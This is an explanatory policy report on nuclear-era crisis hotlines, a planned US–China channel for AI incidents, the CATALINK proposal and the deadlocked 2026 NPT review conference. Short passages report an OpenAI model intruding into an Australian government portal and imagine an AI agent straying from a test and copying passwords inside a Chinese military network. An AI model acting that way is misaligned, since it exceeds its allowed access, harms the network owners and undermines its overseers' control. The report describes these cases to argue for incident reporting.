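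The recipient of a hotline message has to be sure who sent it. The 1963 hotline linked teleprinters in Washington and Moscow by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government encrypted its messages with a tape of random characters and delivered a matching tape through its embassy in the other capital. If a message decoded into readable text, the sender must have had the right tape, so the encryption also proved where the message came from. Operators tested the line every hour, so they would normally discover a fault before the line was needed in a crisis.

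On the hotline, Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side translated the messages it received. This saved the sender time and gave the recipient the other leader's exact words, which matter when a translator has to judge whether a phrase is a threat.

The message must then reach someone who can act on it. The 1963 memorandum requires each government to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. Norway told the Russian government weeks in advance about a research rocket launch in January 1995, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews. They mistook the rocket for a possible missile from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase.

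The last step is the reply. An operator can confirm within moments that a message has arrived, but an answer usually needs a decision by the leadership. The 1963 memorandum commits the two governments to keep the line working but does not require their leaders to use it or to answer a message.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum the following June and opened the line in August. The designers chose text rather than the red telephone of popular accounts. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that they wanted leaders to have time to read carefully before they responded.

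The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when the Six-Day War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin sent a message that morning. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that it was not connected to the White House, so staff had to arrange a connection. Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages over the next few days.

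On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin warned over the same line that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Even this threat was probably safer in writing, because Johnson could read what would set off Soviet action instead of guessing it from troop movements.

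Freeman and McFarland write that the two powers used the line dozens of times during the Cold War. In 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

### Duties to notify

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the accidents agreement. It made some warnings a legal duty. Each government must notify the other at once of an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same when such a risk could arise because its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or because there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Each must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

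The clause on interference is the closest precedent for reporting an AI incident. It applies when the warning network shows signs of interference, so a government does not have to work out who is responsible before sending a notice. But the agreement binds only the United States and Russia, and there is no well-known case of either sending an urgent notice under it.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after their warships had followed each other so closely that some collided. The agreement requires commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, bans simulated attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and requires three to five days' notice of exercises that endanger shipping or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from the two navies review them once a year. Serious incidents became less common,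 and the navies kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were very poor. It probably helped that the subject was narrow and that sailors on both sides wanted to avoid collisions.

The two governments agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centres handle routine notices, while leaders' messages go through the hotline. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test, including the planned date, launch area and landing area. The centres also exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said that year that it would still announce launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in 2026.

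In 2013 the two governments also began to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration sent one in October 2016, telling Russia not to interfere in the American presidential election. Russia has always denied interfering. The centres are some evidence that an existing channel can be extended to cover a new technology, though they could not settle who was responsible for a hostile act.

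The practice of giving notice of missile launches has spread further than the others. Russia and China agreed in 2009 to tell each other about ballistic missile launches. More than 140 states subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political declaration that asks them to announce such launches in advance. China does not subscribe, but it gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice.

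### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have several agreements of this kind and still keep some of them despite repeated fighting. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack those sites. A 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of any nuclear weapon accident that could spread fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war.

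The most useful line between India and Pakistan connects their armies' directors general of military operations, who have had a hotline since 1971. On 10 May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, Pakistan's director general telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Both governments were ready to stop and others were pressing them to, so the call was not the only reason the conflict ended. But it let them settle the time quickly, through officers who could give the orders.

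The hotline between India and Pakistan did not help on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Neither notification agreement clearly applied, because the 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missile tests and the missile carried no nuclear weapon. India could still have used the hotline. It publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately. This case seems especially relevant to AI incidents, because the government at fault may hesitate to report an embarrassing accident until it understands what happened.

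### The lines between Washington and Beijing

In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) counts nine major political and military crises between the United States and China since 1949. The two countries have set up many communication channels, mostly after such crises. In 1998 they agreed on a secure telephone link between the presidents and on regular talks about safety at sea. They added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008 and later equipped it for video. Two memoranda in 2014 covered notice of major military activities and rules for encounters between their forces. A cybercrime hotline followed in 2016.

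China has often declined to use these channels when the United States most wanted it to. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called a mistake, President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's calls for several days. American defence chiefs could not reach their counterparts when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

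The defence line was slow even when both sides wanted to use it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) notes that officials need to give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That is too long to wait if an AI system is spreading through computer networks.

Outsiders often can't tell which hotlines still work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (July 2026) urged the five nuclear-weapon states to disclose the condition of their hotlines. The table gives some of the more recent public evidence.

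| Channel | Who it connects | Recent public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | Heads of government | The Kremlin said in November 2024 that a secure line existed but was not then in use |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Duty officers in Washington and Moscow | Notices under New START stopped in 2023; Russia promised to continue launch notices |
| US–Russia deconfliction line (2022) | US European Command and Russia's defence ministry | The United States had used it once by November 2022 |
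| India–Pakistan military line (1971) | Directors general of military operations | They used it to agree the ceasefire of May 2025 |
| US–China presidential link (1998) | Presidents | The governments seldom disclose which line carries a call |
| US–China Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Defence ministers and senior commanders | China refused a call in February 2023; the ministers spoke by video in April 2024 |

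### The two plans of September 2026

The AI incident channel and the planned military memorandum came out of the same summit in Washington, but they are separate projects. Bessent promoted the channel, and the two militaries are responsible for the memorandum.

Each government has published a single sentence about the AI channel. Bessent added a little detail in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he described a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. He had earlier said, in a remark Lonergan quotes, that the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

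The two militaries have had a working group on crisis communication, the subject of their planned memorandum, since 2020. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. A Pentagon official responsible for China and a Chinese senior colonel led the talks, which also covered "additional channels" for managing crises. The American account describes the meetings as annual, while China's defence ministry, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), calls this one the fourth. Annual meetings since 2020 would have numbered more than four, so the talks seem to have lapsed at times.

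Washington appears to have caused some of the delay over the memorandum. The South China Morning Post's sources said that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, but that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. Tserkovny (Церковный, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report for a Russian magazine in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions the memorandum, so it was probably still unsigned.

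### What the governments have left undecided

The most important open question about the AI channel is what counts as an incident. Elmgren and Koh suggest an event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is hacked or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that demands an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. It would probably also leave out the OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian government portal. According to EconoTimes, the portal held health insurance statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The intrusion therefore didn't call for a large-scale response, yet Beijing would have wanted an explanation for a similar one in China. A threshold based on damage may be too high for a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings.

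Bessent spoke of each country reporting incidents with its own models. But anyone can download and modify a model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If criminals in a third country use a modified Chinese model to attack American hospitals, it is unclear whether Beijing should report the attack, or would even know about it.

Neither government has named the staff who would run the channel. Elmgren and Koh would have civilians run it, because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. China's foreign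 ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a wider structure with military, technical and industry subgroups, modelled on the talks about safety at sea. Its members would first agree on definitions and notification procedures, and later review incidents together.

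Nobody has decided what evidence a notice should contain. Server addresses and activity logs would make a notice more credible, but could reveal how a government detects intruders or how a company's model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with technical information that isn't sensitive.

Neither government has accepted a duty to reply. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and limited to technical facts, which makes it easier to agree on but lets either side stay silent. A duty to acknowledge receipt would be a reasonable middle course, because it would be a small commitment and the sender would know that the message had arrived.

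### An intrusion of unknown origin

A hypothetical case shows why these details matter. Staff guarding a Chinese military network find an AI agent moving through it and copying passwords. The network also carries data from missile-warning radars, and the agent's traffic comes from rented servers in Oregon. The agent could be part of an American military operation, a company's model that has strayed from a test, or the work of criminals or another government using American servers. Chinese leaders may have little time to find out. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that interference with a nuclear command network could leave either capital minutes to judge whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

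The Chinese staff must first decide whether the event belongs on the AI channel. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, but nobody in Beijing knows yet whether this is one. If the channel is only for accidents, China has to find out what caused the event before it can use the channel to ask for help with that. A rule like the interference clause of 1971 would work better, because staff could report an AI agent in a warning network regardless of who had sent it.

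Someone then has to send the message, but the unit that found the agent is military, while the channel's staff may be civilian. Freeman and McFarland explain that lower-ranking Chinese officials risk charges of foreign influence if they contact another government directly, and that no one wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A standard form that the leadership had approved beforehand could save much of this time. Officials might use it to report the time, the type of network and the server addresses, and to ask the Americans to check, without accusing them of anything.

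The Americans need to know that a message from Beijing is genuine. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American officials and experts that new crisis lines with China could become tools of attack or deception. Codes exchanged in advance can show that Beijing sent the message, but not that it is true. China could in principle report a fake intrusion to see how quickly the Americans trace a server.

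An American duty officer acknowledges the message, has it translated and passes it to CAISI, which asks the AI companies whether any of them is running an agent on those servers. Someone must also ask the US military, which may refuse to tell a civilian official about a secret operation. A quick denial of US responsibility could therefore be sincere but wrong.

Suppose a company does recognise the agent, and Washington tells Beijing that the agent will be shut down at 3:10. If the intrusion stops then, Beijing learns that the Americans can control the agent. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a military operation would also stop if its commander called it off.

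The explanation would be much more convincing if Washington sent its warning before the Chinese found anything, because a government would rarely announce its own secret operation. But Washington can only do this if the company notices the incident quickly and reports it to the government. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped within both countries. They would set up the channel anyway, since negotiating it will take time and the risks are growing.

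### Silence and the fear of rewarding risk

The US-China record gives good reason to doubt that the new channel would work. Freeman and McFarland find that China tends to suspend communications during a crisis and negotiate new mechanisms afterwards to repair relations. If this pattern holds, a signed memorandum would show that relations had improved, but would be little evidence of whether China would answer in a crisis.

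Chinese leaders have several reasons to be wary of military hotlines. Beijing wants American ships and aircraft to stop operating close to China. It sees rules and hotlines for encounters as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for the Americans to continue conduct that China considers dangerous. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker military power cannot be as open as the stronger one. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give up that chance.

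However, China did respond in the autumn of 2020, when it feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland contrast this with the balloon incident of 2023. In 2020 China feared an imminent attack and wanted to know what the Americans intended, whereas in 2023 it had less to learn from a call and was angry that they had shot down the balloon.

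An AI accident could resemble either case. If an American model were running out of control in Chinese power stations, Beijing would urgently want information that only Washington or the developer had, and would probably take the call. If a Chinese model caused the damage, Beijing might well prefer to stay silent until it had an explanation it could defend, as India did in 2022.

The objection about rewarding risky conduct is weaker for AI accidents than for patrols near China. If the channel halved the expected harm from each accident, for example, it would still reduce total harm unless it also made accidents more than twice as common. That seems unlikely because AI companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, and engineers are unlikely to skip a safety test because two governments have a hotline. With a surveillance flight, the same government sends the aircraft and makes the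 reassuring call. The objection would be stronger if governments began to routinely excuse AI-enabled espionage as an accident.

Better design can reduce the problem of unanswered hotlines. Freeman and McFarland discuss researcher Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text line that lets a junior official confirm receipt without replying. An unanswered phone call conveys nothing, but a text can deliver its warning even to a government that is refusing to talk. This is enough when the sender mainly wants to explain something, but not when the sender needs something back. In 2016, for example, the crew of a Chinese ship that had seized an American underwater drone acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them.

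Regular use would also help keep the channel in working order, so Elmgren and Koh want staff to exchange routine information between emergencies. They also address the worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, arguing that neither government could easily use the channel as leverage if both fear AI accidents about equally. China's 2025 emergency plan is encouraging because it lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but nobody will know whether Beijing sees the channel as different from the older lines until a serious accident happens during a political dispute.

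### CATALINK and the case for a shared line

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, most of which have no dedicated hotline. A war could also involve several of these states at once. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology propose CATALINK, a crisis communication system that the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would share. The design combines a simple, secure device for sending short messages with a network that can reroute them if some paths fail. The hardware and software would be open source, so each government could inspect them instead of having to trust a rival's equipment.

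The designers also want the system to work during a nuclear war. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines and global catastrophic risk, warns that existing lines may fail under nuclear attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a cyber operation, when leaders would need them to stop the fighting. The study acknowledges that nobody has tested a hotline for this purpose and that the evidence for hotlines in crises is uncertain. It argues for a more resilient line on the basis of expected value, because a nuclear war could kill so many people that even a small chance of ending one early would justify the modest cost. This argument is persuasive within limits, since the line would be useful only if leaders also survived and wanted to stop fighting.

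Getting governments to join CATALINK would be harder than building it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), China typically prefers private, direct, bilateral communication when it really wants to defuse a crisis, and treats multilateral forums as places for publicity. China might still join, since a shared network could carry private messages between two leaders. But its preference for privacy suggests that Beijing would resist a system that let other governments read its messages or publicly demand a reply.

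Many countries support crisis communication in general. At the NPT conference in spring 2026, 50 countries backed a joint statement, organised by Switzerland, that measures including crisis communication channels and notification had "helped prevent nuclear conflict for decades". A separate group that included the United States and the United Kingdom called for "crisis-proof communication lines". The Institute for Security and Technology, which is promoting its own project, CATALINK, sees growing momentum in this, but neither text endorses CATALINK in the passages the institute quotes. The institute also concedes that the political moment for a multilateral channel "may feel far off". Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the NPT conferences, so CATALINK's supporters would have to persuade them elsewhere.

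## The Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences and talks among the nuclear powers

The review conferences of the NPT bring the five nuclear-weapon states together with nearly every country that has renounced nuclear weapons. At the latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, three successive drafts contained a call for human control over nuclear weapons. The call was dropped a day before the end, and the conference closed without adopting any substantive text. Smaller talks among the nuclear powers have made little more progress. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and China has refused an American proposal for talks among all five.

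### The bargain and the review cycle

Under the NPT, which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, through inspections and accounting known as safeguards. In exchange, these states may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI obliges all parties, above all the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Compliance with the two commitments is hard to compare, because inspectors can measure a stock of uranium but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspections.

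Review conferences partly make up for this by letting the other parties demand an account from the five. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and Arab states agreed partly because the conference also adopted a resolution on ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 the parties agreed on an action plan. They have not agreed on a substantive document since.

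Preparatory meetings take place in the three years before each conference. The next meetings are in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the conference follows in 2031. At the conference, delegations first set out their positions. The president then circulates a draft, collects comments, consults governments in private and redrafts.

The conference president can apply the most pressure on the last day, by formally tabling a widely supported text. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that this forces the remaining objectors to block the text in front of everyone. Because no delegation wants to be the only one blocking the text, the threat of tabling it can persuade a reluctant government to accept it.

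### Five drafts in sixteen days

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the 2026 conference. He circulated a first draft on 6 May, unusually early, to leave time for bargaining. It was 13 pages long and kept to principles, because long passages on current wars had caused trouble before. Revisions followed on 13, 17 and 21 May, and a final text came out at midnight as the last day began. The biggest cut came on 21 May, from 112 paragraphs to 52, according to the counts in *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

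The table compares the first and last drafts, apart from the passage on human control.

| Subject | First draft, 6 May | Final draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian arms control | Regret that New START had expired; a call to negotiate a successor | No mention |
| Nuclear risk reduction | A call on the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war | Voluntary measures and dialogue |
| First use | A call on the five to declare that they will not use nuclear weapons first | No mention |
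| Humanitarian harm | Catastrophic consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Catastrophic consequences of "nuclear war" |
| Nuclear weapons on allies' territory | Concern about any new arrangement | No mention |
| North Korea | A passage on its nuclear programme | No mention |
| Ukraine | "Grave concern" about its nuclear facilities | General wording on the safety of nuclear facilities in war |
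| Iran | Concern about its breach of safeguards and about attacks on its facilities | Iran "can never" seek nuclear weapons, in brackets |

Several of these changes can be traced to particular countries. Elbahtimy thinks dropping New START from the text removed a major American objection, because Washington regards the old two-country framework for arms control as out of date. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia wanted the North Korean passage removed because "this issue is closed". Mexico objected that changing "any use" to "nuclear war" would "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons", since the evidence of humanitarian harm comes from two bombs and many tests, and no nuclear war has taken place. Russia had pressed for the narrower wording, and an American delegate had also suggested that not every use would be catastrophic.

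The five nuclear-weapon states disagree bitterly about one another's arsenals, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Most states defended the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, however, and language supporting it survived American attempts to delete it.

Viet's draft of 21 May would have given the other parties something new, a session at each review conference where each of the five nuclear powers would answer questions on its national report. UN staff would collect the questions beforehand. By the next day he had limited the proposal to the next review cycle and moved the session to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations.

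The consensus rule explains this pattern of cuts. A president who needs every state's agreement removes the passages over which a state credibly threatens to reject the draft. Governments that can do without a document make the most credible threats, so the states that most want an agreed text have the least influence over what it says. By the end, Elbahtimy found, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed.

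### The Iran paragraph

The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking Iran again in February 2026. Iran is a party to the NPT, and the sites were under IAEA safeguards, but the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Each side therefore came to New York with a grievance that had some basis in the treaty.

Viet's first draft mentioned both the breach and the attacks. Iran objected to being singled out, and the United States objected to the line on attacks. Viet removed both passages from the second draft but kept a call for a diplomatic solution and for Iranian cooperation with inspectors. Iran then complained that the line on attacks was gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). In the draft of 21 May, Viet replaced the call for diplomacy with the sentence "Iran can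 never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". That sentence stayed in the final text, in brackets to show that it was still in dispute.

Iran already had a duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the word "never" goes further than the treaty, which lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. The sentence also named no other country. The United States insisted on keeping the passage, and Iran rejected it.

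Viet did not table either version of the draft. Iran would have had to object if the text included the paragraph, and the United States probably would have objected if it did not, so his choice would have determined who was blamed. He told reporters that "no one blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus" and said he had wanted to stay neutral.

This spared both governments a formal refusal, but they still blamed each other. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said his government would have joined the final draft and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Iran's delegate spoke of 168 students killed in their classrooms on 28 February and said two nuclear-armed states were misusing the conference to distort reality. The United States then proposed adopting the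 paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but the proposal also failed because Russia and China refused to separate those paragraphs from the rest of the draft.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the conference could have failed even if the Iran paragraph had been settled, since South Korea was unhappy about the deletion concerning North Korea and Europeans were unhappy about Ukraine. Viet never formally put the text forward, so nobody knows how many of these governments would have let it pass.

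### How 2026 differed from 2015 and 2022

The 2015 dispute concerned the conference's own promise, made in a 1995 resolution, to pursue a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The final draft required the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone by March 2016. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected the deadline and argued that the states of the region, including Israel, first had to agree on terms. Arab states had already waited twenty years for the resolution to take effect.

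In 2022 Russia alone refused the final draft, because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied. Deleting those references might have won Russia over while angering Ukraine and its allies, and Viet made that concession in 2026. A similar concession could not settle the dispute over Iran, because any wording that satisfied one of the two opponents would have lost the other's support.

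Chatham House concludes that review conferences should not judge active conflicts. It points to 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union set their quarrels aside and helped reach consensus, even though their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in a case like Iran's. An alleged breach of safeguards and an attack on safeguarded facilities are both central to the treaty, and a review that left them out would be a poor measure of whether the treaty is working.

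### Human control of nuclear weapons in the drafts

Two unofficial comparisons of the drafts, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, give the fullest record of the wording. A user of the AI system Claude published them with a warning that they are unverified. Their wording matches that of the passages also quoted by Elbahtimy, the United Nations and the Arms Control Association.

| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technology |
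|---|---|---|
| 6 May | "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Talks on reducing risks such as interference in command and control; AI not named |
| 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", at all times | The same, but naming AI |
| 17 May | "Full and effective" control and involvement over the same decisions | AI named; interference no longer mentioned; possible benefits added |
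| 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| 22 May | Nothing | The same phrase |

The first change made the commitment more precise but probably narrower. Control "over nuclear weapons" could cover the targeting plans and warning systems around them, while control over "decisions to employ" them is close to what the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in Lima in 2024. Some delegations had asked for the change. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported the first version and several wanted to specifically require human control over decisions on use. Supporters of some version of the language included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

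Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and that the language was dropped from the final version. Rauf is right that it was dropped, and Sethi and Samudra also report that Russia objected, calling it unnecessary. But it was dropped earlier than Rauf says, because Viet had already removed it from the draft of 21 May. Russia may have been the only opponent, but this is unconfirmed. Sethi and Samudra name no other, but much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, where a second government could have let Russia do the objecting.

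Russia does not publicly dispute the principle of human control. It wrote in its report to the conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). The United States promised in its report to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and for carrying them out. France and Britain made a similar promise in 2022, and China joined the affirmation in Lima. All five have therefore accepted human control in some form, though their wording differs.

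The objection may have had more to do with the rest of the paragraph. The draft of 17 May also asked all parties to discuss the subject and try to agree on measures to reduce the risks. That would have given more than 180 states without nuclear weapons a continuing reason to ask how the five use AI in some of their most secret systems. Sethi and Samudra suspect the nuclear-armed states of keeping human control as a bargaining chip for later. Little evidence supports this, and it fits poorly with the promises the five have already published. A simpler explanation seems to be that they were reluctant to answer questions.

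### The five-power process

The five also meet by themselves, in what diplomats call the P5 process. Britain proposed it in 2008 and hosted the first conference in 2009. The chair rotates, and the group has no secretariat. Its early joint statements, collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describe talks on verification, nuclear doctrines and a China-led glossary of nuclear terms. Even a modest product like a glossary can help, because governments can misread each other's doctrines if they mean different things by a word such as "deterrence".

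The group's best-known text is a statement of 3 January 2022, in which the leaders of the five affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in 1985. The leaders also said that none of their weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state. The statement did not commit any of the five to change a weapon, a plan or an alert level, and it did not mention AI. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness. The 1985 sentence has still kept some authority, and Viet made it the first operative paragraph of his draft of 21 May.

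The process has continued at a lower level. The five met in Riyadh and Geneva in 2024 under Russia's chairmanship, and discussed doctrines in Dubai that December under China's. Britain took over the chair in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year, on doctrines, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce it. Chatham House considers the dialogue stalled but still sees it as a crucial means of achieving modest measures on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication.

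For AI in nuclear command, talks among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT have an advantage over the NPT conference, because all the participants own the systems being discussed and they can talk in private. But these talks leave out the other four nuclear-armed states.

### American, Chinese and Russian positions on nuclear talks

The United States and China held rare official talks on arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry. The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal and suggested practical steps to reduce risk, and later complained that Beijing had not given a substantive answer. In July 2024 China suspended consultations on a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan, a clear case of issue linkage. Beijing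 argued that Washington had destroyed the political conditions for talks, and Washington replied that China was refusing talks that would make both countries safer.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed inspections. Russia, which had already suspended its participation, offered to respect the limits for a year beyond the treaty's end if the United States did the same. *P-5 Perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Sokov, 2026) notes that the treaty expired without even an informal agreement to keep the limits. No agreement now restricts the two largest nuclear arsenals, for the first time in over fifty years.

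The United States wants the next negotiation to include China. At the NPT conference, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, criticised China's build-up and accused it of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denies. He also said Article VI applies to all five nuclear-weapon states. The United States had therefore proposed "multilateral strategic stability" talks, covering transparency, risk reduction and testing. On 21 May the United States, Britain and France encouraged all five states to take part.

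Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese side in 2023, told the same conference that China had "no interest" in the proposal. He called it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. He accused that country of exaggerating foreign nuclear threats as a pretext for spending trillions of dollars on modernising its own weapons. China and Russia urged Washington to take up the Russian offer on New START's limits first. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also rejected the premise of the American talks, saying the conditions for an equitable dialogue were "fundamentally lacking", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

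Much of the disagreement between Washington and Beijing depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. Kimball puts the United States and Russia at just under 800 long-range launchers each and China at about 550, including silos without missiles. If launchers are the measure, China is not far behind the other two, and the United States would be taking a risk by accepting limits with Russia alone. But the United States and Russia own roughly 90 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. Measured that way, they should make reductions before China joins the negotiations, and opening China's much smaller force to scrutiny would make it easier to target.

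China's position does not justify avoiding talks on risk reduction, which need not involve cuts. The American proposal is vague, and Kimball warns that five states with such different forces and doctrines could negotiate for years without result. He wants bilateral talks to start at once and suggests that the five freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers, which could be checked by satellite. A freeze would suit the United States better than China, which is adding launchers fastest, but it would be simple and would not require on-site inspections.

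### The three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (National Committee on US–China Relations, 2026) calls it the first summit of the three countries. Nuclear arms appear to have come up, but there is little public evidence of this. The committee's summary does not mention them, and there is no public sign that the leaders agreed on limits or a date for negotiations.

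The combination of the United States, Russia and China is still interesting because it includes the three largest nuclear arsenals and leaves out Britain and France, whose forces are small. Trump has long wanted a three-way deal. In May, after visiting Beijing, he said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", though China had made no commitment. A meeting of leaders could let Xi discuss nuclear weapons without conceding that China belongs in a formal negotiation, but it is impossible to tell whether that happened without some record of what they said.

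### The deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament

All nine states with nuclear weapons are among the 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which ought to make it the best place to negotiate with all of them. But its members need consensus even to start negotiations.

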